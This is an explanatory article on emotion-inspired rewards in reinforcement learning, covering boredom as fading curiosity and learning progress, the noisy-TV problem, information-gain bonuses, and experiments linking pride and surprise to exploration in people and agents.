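# Emotion-inspired rewards in reinforcement learning: boredom, pride and related signals, and their effects on exploration and learning

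## How an emotion-like signal enters an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward normally reflects a task. For example, an agent in a maze might gain a point for reaching the exit and lose points for hitting a wall. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have given their agents an additional reward modelled on an emotion. A boredom term lowers the reward for situations from which the agent no longer learns, a pride term adds reward after success, and other terms are modelled on dissatisfaction or fear. The names come from psychology, but each term is a number the program computes from its own data, and the method does not require the agent to feel anything.

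### States, actions and values

At each step of learning, the agent observes a *state*, such as its cell in the maze, and picks an *action*, such as a move north. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) places the source of the reward in the agent's environment, meaning everything outside the learning component. This includes a robot's battery gauge and its log of past errors. So a number that the robot computes about itself can reach the learning component as a reward, just as the point for finding the exit does.

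The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of its future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the return.

To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of the return that each action leads to. This estimate is the action's *value*, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of such values and corrects one entry after every step:

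Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The expression in brackets, called the *temporal-difference error*, is how much better or worse the step turned out than the table's estimate. The learning rate α, often around 0.1, sets how far the entry moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally takes a random one to explore.

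This works badly when the task reward is *sparse*, meaning zero almost everywhere. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) describes a typical case, a 20 × 20 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If the table starts at zero, every step before the first success gives an error of 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0, so the table doesn't change and the agent keeps wandering.

If start and goal lie in opposite corners with no inner walls in the way, the shortest route takes 38 moves, while a random walk needs roughly 3,100 on average. The agent learns very little even from its first arrival. With α = 0.1, only the entry for the final move rises, from 0 to 0.1. On a later success, the entry for the move before it rises to about 0.01, so value spreads back from the goal one cell at a time. A computer can run a few thousand steps almost instantly, but in larger worlds, or ones where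 a wrong move ends the attempt, the agent may never reach the goal. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this kind of reward is convenient to write down because it only has to test whether the agent has reached the goal. However, it gives the agent no guidance on the way.

### Adding a second term

The usual remedy is to pay the agent for something else as well:

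total reward = task reward + β × added reward

The weight β sets how much the added reward counts relative to the task reward. In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) surveyed 52 papers and found that whenever emotion modified the reward, it did so through a sum of this kind. Yu and colleagues give a common variant in which the two weights are λ and 1 − λ, so increasing the weight on the added reward reduces the weight on the task reward.

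The Q-learning rule is unchanged except that the total reward replaces r. Suppose the maze agent earns 0.01 each time it enters a cell it has not visited recently. Its errors are then no longer zero, so the values in its table start to differ within the first few steps, and those differences steer it towards neglected cells long before it finds the goal.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early researcher of artificial curiosity, recognized in 1991 that the mechanism for ordinary goal-directed learning also serves for curiosity and boredom. Barto quotes his remark that "There is no need for devising a separate system". The hard part is therefore choosing the number to add to the reward. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller that tries to bring about situations in which it expects to learn something. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025),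 a review, finds that researchers still frequently use emotional variables as reward.

### Why the agent's reward may differ from the designer's objective

Adding anything to the reward seems like a mistake at first, because a designer who wants the agent to eat could reward it for eating and nothing else.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes the designer's objective from the reward function. The objective, called *fitness*, is a score F(h) for the agent's whole history h. The reward function is what the agent learns from during that history. The *optimal reward* is the reward function that yields the highest expected fitness, averaged over the environments the agent may face, when this particular agent learns from it. The definition does not require the optimal reward to resemble the fitness score.

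Singh and colleagues' test case is a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking adds none. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step after a drink. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave the agent −0.05 per step when it was hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one also penalized thirst. The useful range was narrow, though. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agent kept itself supplied with water but ate too seldom.

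*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer article from the same group (Singh, Lewis and colleagues), adds a case closer to curiosity. A worm sits at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent cannot see it from a distance. Once eaten, it reappears at the end of another corridor. The added reward is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state, so it favours actions the agent has not taken recently in that state. Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating caught 1.086 worms on average, agents acting at random caught 60.51, and agents with the best mixture of the two rewards caught 408.70. That mixture put a weight of 0.989 on the recency reward and 0.147 on eating.

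The search included the fitness-based reward, so its best result could not be worse than that reward's. The size of the gap is more informative, but the first figure overstates the benefit because the food-only agent never explored on purpose and its faulty model of the world led it back to places where worms had been. Compared with random behaviour, the gain is a little under sevenfold, which is still large for one extra term.

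Singh and colleagues attribute the benefit of the extra term to the agent's limits. Their grid agents do not live long enough to learn the best policy from food alone, and the worm-hunter cannot represent where the worm might be. A learner with unlimited time and a full view of a stable world could learn from just the designer's objective. The same reasoning explains their reservations about added rewards built from *potential functions*, which provably leave the best policy unchanged. An agent that can never reach that policy may need a reward that permanently changes its behaviour.

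### Four sources of the signal

Where does an emotion-like number come from? Moerland and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, which overlap in practice.

In rewards based on bodily needs, the agent tracks internal quantities such as energy, each with a desired level. The distance from that level is a drive, and the reward is the fall in the drive from one step to the next. A robot with a desired battery level of 100 that charges from 60 to 90 cuts its drive from 40 to 10 and earns a reward of 30. Plugging in at 100 earns it nothing. When there are several needs, the reward uses a weighted sum of the drives, and the agent switches between goals as the needs change.

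In psychology, an *appraisal* is a person's evaluation of an event, such as whether it is new, matters to them or is within their control. Emotions arise from these evaluations. In an agent, an appraisal is a number computed from its past interactions or its learned model of the world. Examples are the recency term in the worm experiment and relevance, defined as 1/(1 + d), where d is the estimated distance to the goal. The agent's reward can be a weighted sum of several appraisals.

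An emotion-like signal can come from the learning process itself, through the agent's values and rewards. Some researchers interpret a positive temporal-difference error as joy and a negative one as distress, while others compare the recent average reward with the long-run average.

With *hard-wired rules*, the programmer connects a sensor directly to an emotion, for example a collision detector to frustration. The survey rates this group the least useful, because such rules fit only one task and do not explain how an emotion arises.

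Many authors call the task reward *extrinsic* and use *intrinsic* for a reward that the agent computes from its own history, predictions or internal state, but the distinction isn't sharp. Moerland and colleagues group bodily needs with extrinsic reward because food must exist in the world before it can be rewarding, whereas novelty can occur anywhere. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded events lead to fitness.

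### Other places to put an emotion

An emotion signal can affect an agent without changing its reward. It can be part of the state, so that the agent learns separate values for acting while afraid and while not afraid, as the social robot Maggie did. It can set learning parameters, as in Tiwari's proposed "stress" signal, a running average of unpleasant surprises that raises the learning rate up to a fixed ceiling. It can also influence which actions the agent chooses, for instance by making the choice more random or by switching the agent to another behaviour when frustration is high.

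An emotion-like signal can also be meant for a human observer and have no effect on the agent or its reward. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) average the absolute temporal-difference error over the last few steps (five in their grid world). They propose using this average to show a human teacher that the robot is learning even while it fails.

These options affect learning differently, as the sparse maze shows. Before the first success, raising a Q-learning agent's learning rate has no effect because it multiplies an error of zero. More random action helps a little, but it is undirected. An added reward gives the agent something to learn from immediately. Unlike a change in learning rate, it also changes which policies earn the highest return. A stressed agent with a higher learning rate still aims only to reach the exit, while an agent with a fear term in its reward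 also aims to avoid whatever that term measures.

### One word, several formulas

Boredom and pride can be computed from the agent's data. For boredom, the agent needs a model that predicts its next observation. The difference between the predicted and actual observation is the *prediction error*, and the rate at which this error falls is the *learning progress*. If the average error in a situation drops from 0.8 to 0.5 between two stretches of experience, learning progress is 0.3. If the error then stays at 0.5, progress is zero, and a boredom signal lowers the reward for that situation.

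A pride signal needs a record of success, such as the share of the last twenty attempts that reached the exit. If an agent's successes rise from five to twelve, that share rises from 0.25 to 0.6, and the designer can reward either the share itself or its increase. Psychologists class pride as an achievement emotion, meaning one tied to success or failure. Assunção, Castelo-Branco and Menezes (2023), in *Self-mediated exploration in artificial intelligence inspired by cognitive psychology*, built achievement emotions into learning agents, and most of the agents learned links between internal state and exploration like those found in people.

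Neither definition is the only one in use. Tiwari equates boredom with a prediction error near zero, whatever its trend. In front of a screen of random static the two versions disagree: the error stays high, so Tiwari's agent is not bored, but progress is nil, so the other agent is. The survey by Moerland and colleagues collects the same kind of divergence for more familiar emotions:

| Emotion | From bodily needs | From appraisals | From values and rewards |
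|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | High energy, or all drives low | Reaching the goal | Positive temporal-difference error, or a growing positive reward |
| Fear | Pain | Novelty, in combination with pain | Worst value ever recorded for the situation, or an anticipated negative error |
| Anger | Hunger together with high energy and "homesickness" | Lack of progress | A shrinking positive reward |

The choice of formula changes what the agent does. If fear is defined as the worst value on record, it never fades, and the agent keeps treating a place as dangerous after the danger has gone. If fear is an anticipated negative error, it shrinks in a predictable world as the value table becomes accurate, even where the danger remains. Pain returns with every collision. A result about "fear" in one of these agents is therefore weak evidence about the others, and according to the survey, many papers do not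 specify their formulas in enough detail to repeat the work.

Researchers also measure the same appraisal in different ways. For "control", one group counts visits to a state, another takes the ratio of successes to failures, and a third checks for the absence of obstacles. Eight years after the survey, *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a review of emotion in AI systems, still describes defining affective rewards as a central challenge.

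## Boredom: rewards that fade when the agent stops learning

Research on boredom signals starts from curiosity, which provides the reward that later fades. The simplest curiosity reward is the prediction error of the agent's *world model*, which forecasts its next observation. The agent therefore seeks out places that its model predicts badly, and the data it gathers there improve the model.

As the model improves, its error falls, and so does the reward. Schmidhuber described this side effect as boredom. A familiar situation stops producing reward, and the controller turns to parts of the environment that are still unpredictable. The scheme has no separate formula for boredom, which occurs only if the error goes down.

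### The noisy TV

In some places the prediction error never goes down. Suppose a maze contains a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches.

The maze also has a corridor that the model can learn. The reward there, the model's squared error, is 1 on the first visit and halves with each later visit. By the fourth visit it is 0.125, half the reward for a step in front of the screen. The corridor's total reward can never exceed 2, however often the agent visits, and the agent can earn that much in eight steps in front of the screen. An agent that maximises prediction error will therefore end up watching the screen permanently.

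Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem. Hou, An and Du credit it to a 2018 paper by Yuri Burda and colleagues and distinguish two forms (*Beyond Noisy-TVs*, 2025). In the first, the noise comes from a fixed part of the environment, like a TV that is already on. In the second, one of the agent's own actions produces the noise, as if the agent held the remote control. The second form is harder to escape because the agent can produce the noise anywhere.

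Schmidhuber had already identified the weakness in 1991, along with a related one. Some parts of an environment are learnable but difficult, and a sensible learner would start with the easy parts. A reward for raw error steers the agent toward the difficult parts first, because the reward is highest where the model is worst.

Newer work still uses versions of the older scheme. Saglam and Kozat (2022), in *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control*, write that an intrinsic reward should diminish with repetition until the agent becomes "bored". Their method, however, trains an exploration network to steer the agent towards states where its value estimates are most wrong. That incentive fades only if the value errors can fall, and some error always remains where the task's own rewards are random.

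### From error to learning progress

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward learning progress instead of error. The corridor's error drops from 1 to 0.5 between the first and second visits, so the reward is 0.5. The next two rewards are 0.25 and 0.125. The screen's error stays at 0.25, so its reward is 0 from the start. The agent therefore prefers the corridor while it is learning there, and has no reason to stay afterwards.

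Learning progress also limits the total reward the agent can get from any one place. Each reward is the difference between two successive errors, so the rewards add up to the first error minus the last. For the corridor, that total is at most 1, however often the agent returns. The total can exceed this limit if training in other rooms makes the model forget what it learned about the corridor. The error there then rises while the agent is away, and the agent can be rewarded again for reducing it.

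In Schmidhuber's implementation, a separate "confidence" network learns to predict the world model's error in each situation. After every step, both networks train on the new observation. The agent receives any task reward plus the drop in the predicted error, and Q-learning maximises the sum. Schmidhuber tested this in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. In the best case, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where it could still improve. He compared it with no other method.

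### Measuring progress in noisy data

Learning progress is harder to measure than error. The method that needs the least computation is to compare the model's error on one observation before and after training on it. But training pulls the prediction towards the observation even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for the screen, the screen shows 1, and the update moves the prediction a tenth of the way, to 0.55. The squared error on that observation falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, an apparent progress of 0.0475. Every later flip produces a similar amount.

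In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested this one-step measure in a 30 × 30 grid with no task reward. Each cell in one half shows its own fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the world model's average error on the learnable cells, over five runs per method.

Agents that moved at random ended with an error of 2.35. Agents rewarded for raw prediction error ended at 7.11, about the same as predicting 0.5 for every pixel, so their models had learned nothing useful about the learnable half. Agents rewarded for one-step progress ended at 2.94, still worse than moving at random. Random movement does well here because the grid has no inner walls, so a wandering agent soon drifts into the learnable half. Agents given a bonus for rarely visited cells ended at 5.59, as this bonus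 rewards visits to random cells as much as visits to learnable ones.

Bhaskara and Wang attribute the weak result of one-step progress to its reliance on a single noisy observation. Their solution is a second network, the critic, which learns how much error usually remains after an update. The reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate:

reward = current error − estimated error that will remain

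For the coin screen, this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 once the critic has learned the screen's noise level. If the critic's estimate is too low, the screen keeps giving reward and the agent keeps returning, but the critic uses the data from these visits to correct its estimate. In the grid, the critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps. The final error was 1.86, compared with 1.74 for an agent given the true noise level. Agents using the critic spent 71% of their last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement.

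The formula comes from a broader objective that rewards the agent, after every update, for the total fall in error over all the transitions it has ever visited. Without discounting, the intermediate errors for each visit cancel, leaving the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training. The critic estimates that final error. Schmidhuber's two ideas both approximate this difference. The raw prediction-error reward assumes that the final error is zero, while one-step progress is a less crude approximation that uses the error after a single update instead.

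Hou and colleagues also train a second network, but theirs predicts how large the previous world model's error would have been. The reward is the logarithm of that predicted error minus the logarithm of the current error. Because of the logarithms, halving the error from 1 to 0.5 gives the same reward, 0.69, as halving it from 0.5 to 0.25. In the corridor, the agent keeps getting this reward for each halving until the error stops shrinking.

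| Reward | Learnable corridor, first three payments | Coin-flip screen |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25 at every step |
| Learning progress | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0 |
| Error minus the error that will remain | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0 |
| Progress on a logarithmic scale | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column hold only once the agent's estimates are accurate, which takes time. Hou and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. One image always led to itself, while another led to a randomly chosen digit. Their reward dropped to zero for both after about 150 training steps. A competing method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400. Until then it rewarded the two differently, so an agent would have favoured the image with the random outcome.

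Rewards that protect an agent from noise can make it explore less when there is no noise. Hou and colleagues tested this in Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They removed the usual rewards, scattered a few new ones at random and measured how much of the state space each agent visited. Their learning-progress agent covered 76.5% without noise and 67.0% when one of its actions could trigger random observations. An agent rewarded for disagreement among several models covered 91.2% without noise and 61.0% with it. Coverage fell most, from 90.9% to 12.8%, for an agent rewarded for a refined form of prediction error, measured only on features the agent can influence. This drop is clear, but the lead of learning progress under noise is uncertain because each method had only five runs and results varied widely between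 them.

### An agent that tires of its own habits

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, give boredom an explicit place in the algorithm. Their reward also measures progress, but the progress is that of a second model, which learns what the agent usually does. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. A *forward model* predicts the next state from the current state and the action. It plays the part of the world model in the earlier schemes.
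2. A *meta-model* predicts the next state from the current state alone. It has no information about the action, so it must average over the actions that the policy tends to take.
3. The program computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero if they agree and large if knowing the action changes the prediction a lot.
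4. An update to the meta-model reduces the divergence. Yu and colleagues call this *devaluation* and identify it with boredom, since an outcome that the meta-model already expects has lost its novelty.
5. The reward is the divergence before the update minus the divergence after it.
6. A value function estimates the long-run sum of these rewards, and the policy shifts towards actions that increase it.

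In a maze, for example, turning left at a junction always leads to room A and turning right always leads to room B. The forward model already predicts both perfectly, while the meta-model starts by giving each room a probability of 50%. When the agent turns left, the divergence is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. If the update raises the meta-model's probability for room A to 80%, the divergence drops to 0.22 and the agent receives the difference, 0.47, as its reward. If another left turn raises the probability to 90%, the reward is only 0.12.

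The meta-model now gives room B a probability of 10%, so a right turn has a divergence of 2.30. If the update raises that probability to 20%, the agent receives a reward of 0.69. Repetition has made the left turn dull and the right turn attractive, although the forward model had nothing left to learn about either. A reward based on ordinary learning progress would be zero at this junction. The real system applies the same principle to continuous positions and velocities, using Gaussian predictions.

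Rewarding the fall in divergence is meant to keep the agent moving on. Yu and colleagues argue that rewarding the divergence itself fails, because the updates to the meta-model and the policy would reinforce each other until the policy settled on a single action.

### How much of the gain is due to boredom

Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated square containing an attractor, which pulled the agent in, and several repellers, which pushed it away. At each step the agent chose one of 121 accelerations. There was no task reward, and the only measure of success was the forward model's accuracy. Each agent gathered data for 30,000 steps, and its forward model then trained for another 30,000 steps on those data alone. The test set covered states and actions evenly, including many that an agent caught by the attractor would never see.

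They ran each of six variants 128 times. The errors below are percentages of the largest distance between any two points in the test set.

| Variant | Error after gathering data | Error after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, trained on evenly spread data | 0.84% | 0.84% |
| Boredom reward | 1.72% | 1.24% |
| Ordinary learning progress of the forward model | 1.76% | 1.29% |
| Rewards copied from boredom agents at the same time step | 1.76% | 1.30% |
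| Random Gaussian rewards | 2.06% | 1.63% |
| Random walk | 22.3% | 22.1% |

Boredom explains very little of the difference between the boredom agent's final error and the random walk's, which is about eighteen times as high. The boredom agent's error is 20.9 percentage points lower, but random Gaussian rewards alone lower the error by 20.5 points. A likely reason is that a random walker's accelerations cancel out, so the attractor captures it. Random rewards still push the policy towards some actions over others, and an agent that keeps accelerating in one direction can break free. The agents with random rewards often got stuck elsewhere, which fits this explanation.

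The result with copied rewards is more surprising. At each step, the agent received a reward that a boredom agent had earned at the same point in its own run, so the reward contained no information about the receiving agent's behaviour. Its final error was still almost the same as with ordinary learning progress. In this environment, getting rewards of roughly the right size at roughly the right time seems to matter nearly as much as earning them for the right actions. The agents with copied and Gaussian rewards also lacked a value function, so poorer planning may explain some of their remaining disadvantage.

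The fairest comparison is between boredom and ordinary learning progress, because both agents had a value function. Boredom lowered the final error by 0.05 percentage points, or about 4% of the error. This effect is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00006, with 128 runs each). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen boredom run beat a randomly chosen learning-progress run about 64% of the time.

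The oracle's 0.84% is not a realistic target for the agents. The oracle's training data included places near the repellers that an agent can hardly reach, and these places are especially informative about the forces.

The experiment also does not test the noisy-TV problem, since the simulator has no randomness. In theory, the divergence should handle it, because if the forward model and the meta-model both predict even odds for the coin-flip screen, their predictions match and the reward is zero. But the forward model that Yu and colleagues built has no term for randomness in the environment, so it could not represent those odds. The method would also be hard to scale, because the computation needed for the divergence grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables.

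### Boredom in the agent's map

Boredom can also enter the reward indirectly. *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning* (Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that explores without a task and learns a map of its environment. The map assigns each state a point in a plane, and the distance between two points should reflect how many steps separate the states. A high-level policy picks one of eight directions on the map, and a low-level policy then moves that way for a fixed number of steps. In the grid mazes, the high-level policy's reward after two or three such moves is the map distance between start and finish.

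The objective that trains the map includes a boredom term, which is the sum of the map distances between successive states along the routes the agent has travelled. Training pushes this sum down, so frequently used routes shrink on the map and earn less reward, whether or not the agent still has something to learn there. If a familiar corridor shrinks from 10 units to 4, an unexplored passage that is 6 units long becomes the better choice.

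Erraqabi and colleagues then removed the term in three grid mazes. In a T-shaped maze, the agent explored only one arm. In a U-shaped maze, it stopped at the end of the first corridor, and in a four-room maze, it stopped after the second room. With the term, it covered all three mazes.

This effect is much more visible than the 4% in the previous experiment, but it is harder to interpret. The evidence is pictures of the learned maps, with no coverage scores. Removing the term also makes the map less accurate. Even when Erraqabi and colleagues removed the need to explore by letting the agent sample every state evenly, the map without the term got distances wrong. In the four-room maze, for example, it placed the third and fourth rooms about equally far from the first. Since the reward is a distance on the map, the agent may have stopped exploring partly because those distances were wrong.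 The ablation shows that this design needs the term, but it doesn't separate the effect of boredom from the effect of a better map.

### Bonuses that vanish once the agent knows its world

Fading is also useful when there is a task to learn, because an added reward that never fades can permanently distort what the agent learns to do. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus equal to *information gain* disappears by itself. Information gain is the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works.

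Suppose the agent watching the coin-flip screen doesn't know whether the coin is fair and considers every possible bias equally likely. The first flip then gives an average reward of about 0.19 nats, where a nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm. After about a hundred flips of a fair coin, the reward for another flip is about 0.005 nats, because the agent has learned nearly all there is to know about the coin. A reward based on prediction error would still be 0.25, because the outcome is as unpredictable as ever.

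Caron and colleagues show that, as data accumulate, the information gain converges to zero and the agent's values converge to those of the original task. They assume that the noise is Gaussian and that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true dynamics. Their proof does not cover prediction error.

The bonus can fade slowly. Caron and colleagues derive a rate that depends on the number of input dimensions and on how smooth the dynamics are. With two dimensions and a smoothness of 2, the bonus shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of observations, so a tenfold reduction requires a thousand times as much data. With eight dimensions, the same reduction requires a million times as much. These figures assume passive data collection, and an agent that chooses its observations well may do better.

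Like learning progress, exact information gain is something the agent can calculate only after it has acted. Caron and colleagues therefore use the *expected* information gain, which they estimate from the disagreement among several models. If all the models give the coin even odds, they agree and the bonus is zero. Because this estimate needs no new observation, the agent can use it to plan a route towards places where it expects to learn.

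A test of this idea used a version of Mountain Car with more noise at high speeds and near the valley floor. Under a random policy, the expected information gain fell towards zero, while the prediction error levelled off well above zero. Agents that planned ahead with a bonus for expected information gain reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 when the bonus was for total unpredictability, which also counts noise. Planning mattered as much as the bonus. In a version with constant noise, agents that used either bonus without planning never reached the goal.

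### Does boredom make people explore?

Yu and colleagues base their algorithm on the claim that boredom leads people to explore unless something prevents it. They acknowledge that psychologists disagree. In some experiments, bored people had a faster heart rate and higher skin conductance, which suggests they were actively looking for something else to do. Other studies associate boredom with low arousal, which looks more like disengagement.

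The evidence on creativity is also divided. In a 1990 study by Larson, people who reported boredom while writing an essay received low scores for creativity, but other researchers have linked boredom to greater creativity. Yu and colleagues point out that Larson's participants were not free to abandon the essay, so their boredom could not lead them to try something else. This explanation is plausible but speculative, and it makes the claim that boredom promotes exploration hard to refute, since a defender can blame almost any failure to explore on some constraint.

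Part of the disagreement may come from the word "boredom". Psychologists distinguish a passing *state* of boredom from *boredom proneness*, a lasting tendency to become bored that affects a person's well-being. Yu and colleagues model only the passing state. According to one theory they cite, this state signals that the current activity is using mental resources that would be more valuable elsewhere. A learning-progress agent behaves in much the same way, leaving a place when it expects to learn more in another.

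There is more direct evidence that people follow learning progress. A 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, from which Hou and colleagues took their method, found that people monitor their own progress as they explore. This finding supports the reward formula more than it supports describing it as boredom, because a person can move towards whatever teaches them the most without first feeling bored by what they leave behind.

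## Pride: rewards for success and growing competence

Psychologists trace pride to success that people attribute to their own ability or effort. *Surprised-curious-confused* (Vogl, Pekrun and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which pride made people persist longer at tasks related to what they were proud of, even when those tasks were effortful and unpleasant.

Pride could also reduce the search for alternatives, because someone who has just succeeded has little reason to try another method. If a learning agent has reached a distant exit once or twice, persistence gives it the practice it needs to get there reliably. But if it has found a roundabout route and earns extra reward whenever that route works, it may never look for a shorter one.

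### Pride and exploration in people

Vogl and colleagues expected pride to increase exploration because it motivates people to stay engaged with a topic. They tested this with a trivia quiz. *Surprise, Curiosity, and Confusion Promote Knowledge Exploration* (Vogl, Pekrun and colleagues, 2019) reports a repeat of the quiz with 169 people online and 78 in a laboratory. Participants judged whether each of 20 statements was true, for example "Ketchup is an American invention", and rated their confidence. After learning whether they were right, they rated how surprised, curious, confused, ashamed and proud they felt. They could then ask for an explanation and up to two more pieces of information about the statement. The number of requests, from 0 to 3, measured exploration.

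The correlations below are within-person, so they show whether people asked for more information when they felt prouder or more surprised than usual.

| Correlation with exploration | Online | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.285 | 0.262 |
| Pride | −0.073 | −0.177 |
| Answering correctly | −0.184 | −0.238 |

Surprised people asked for more explanations. Proud people asked for slightly fewer, but correctness may account for this more simply than pride does. People were much prouder after correct answers (correlations of about 0.56 and 0.63, last row), and they had less need of an explanation when they already knew the answer. If we hold correctness constant, the correlation between pride and exploration is about 0.04 online and −0.04 in the laboratory, which is practically zero.

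Vogl and colleagues found a similar result when they looked only at correct answers. The coefficient for pride was 0.085 in their earlier experiment, 0.062 in the online replication and −0.114 in the laboratory. The pooled estimate was 0.024 (95% confidence interval −0.084 to 0.132), so the quiz results support neither the expected increase in exploration nor a clear decrease.

It was also a weak test of pride. Little depended on the answers, and participants rated their pride after correct ones at only 2.1 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. Asking for more information took little effort, as each piece was 16 words long. Because every piece concerned the statement they had just judged, a request could equally reflect persistence with a topic or a search for something new.

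### An agent whose only input is an emotion

Assunção and colleagues adapted this quiz for artificial agents. Instead of answering general-knowledge questions, each agent used a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers trained the network on 30,000 correctly labelled images until it was 99.2% accurate on a separate test set, then froze it. The experiment used another 30,000 images, half of them falsely labelled, so the network was marked wrong about half the time even though it usually recognised the digit.

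Each step of the experiment worked as follows:

1. The classifier labels one randomly chosen image. Its accuracy on that image is 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
2. A formula turns this accuracy into a score for either pride or surprise.
3. A second network, the *actor*, receives the score as its only input and chooses an exploration rate.
4. The classifier labels a further batch of images of the same type. The exploration rate sets the size of the batch, up to a maximum of 64.
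5. The actor gets a positive reward if accuracy on the batch is higher than on the single image, and a negative one if it is lower. It gets a further reward for a rise in pride or a fall in surprise.

A third network, the *critic*, estimates the return from each choice, and the actor uses these estimates to improve. Assunção and colleagues trained 250 agents with pride and 250 with surprise, each for 100 episodes of 20 steps. They varied the emotion formulas slightly between agents to imitate differences in personality.

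The pride formula is

pride = (100 × C)^(−(1 − accuracy)²) + noise

where C is a number above 1 that differs between agents. The program cuts off any result below 0 or above 1. With C = 2 and no noise, perfect accuracy gives a pride of 1. An accuracy of 0.75 gives 0.72, an accuracy of 0.5 gives 0.27, and complete failure gives 0.005. Pride therefore drops steeply once a quarter or more of the answers are wrong.

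Surprise also depends on confidence, and is high when confidence and accuracy disagree. In its simplest form, the formula amounts to

surprise = 0.5 − 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) × (confidence − 0.5) + noise

With a confidence of 0.9, a failure gives a surprise of 0.9 and a success gives 0.1. The program draws the confidence at random between 0.8 and 1 instead of taking it from the classifier.

After training, the surprise agents explored 15.4% more on average as surprise increased, with 217 of the 250 learning to explore more and 33 less. Most of the pride agents, 222 of 250, explored slightly more as pride increased. On average, exploration still fell by 2.8% because the other 28 explored less, 22 of them by between 25% and 75%. If each of those 22 had dropped by 50 percentage points, they alone would have lowered the average by 4.4 points, more than the whole reported decrease.

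*Self-Emotion-Mediated Exploration in Artificial Intelligence Mirrors* (Assunção, Castelo-Branco and Menezes, 2025), the journal version of the study, concludes that the links between emotion and exploration in the agents are "functionally identical" to those in people. It reports correlations of 0.461 for surprise and −0.237 for pride late in training, with the same signs as the human figures.

### How much of the result the set-up fixes in advance

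The matching signs are much less impressive given what the reward favours. The table shows an agent with C = 2 and a confidence of 0.9. It ignores noise and assumes that half the labels in the batch are false.

| | Label of the single image is true | Label of the single image is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single image → batch | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 |
| Pride, single image → batch | 1 → 0.27 | 0.005 → 0.27 |
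| Surprise, single image → batch | 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.9 → 0.5 |
| Reward for exploring | Negative | Positive |

A single image can only score 0 or 1, while a batch usually scores something in between. The batch score therefore looks like a decline after a success and an improvement after a failure. This would happen with almost any proportion of false labels. If only 10% were false, accuracy on the batch would be about 0.9, still between 0 and 1.

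The best policy is therefore to explore after a failure, not after a success. Since failure produces high surprise and low pride, an agent that learns this policy will explore more when surprised and less when proud. The direction of both results follows from comparing one image with an average, and would be the same if we called the two scores "mismatch" and "match".

The pride result is odd because both groups of agents received essentially the same information, since one score is high when the label is false and the other is high when it is true. An ideal learner would behave identically with either. Yet 217 of the 250 surprise agents learned the direction that the reward favours, compared with 28 of the pride agents. During training, increases in surprise became 38.52% less frequent, while decreases in pride became 5.90% less frequent. The weak average effect of pride seems to reflect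 the agents' failure to learn more than any property of pride as a reward.

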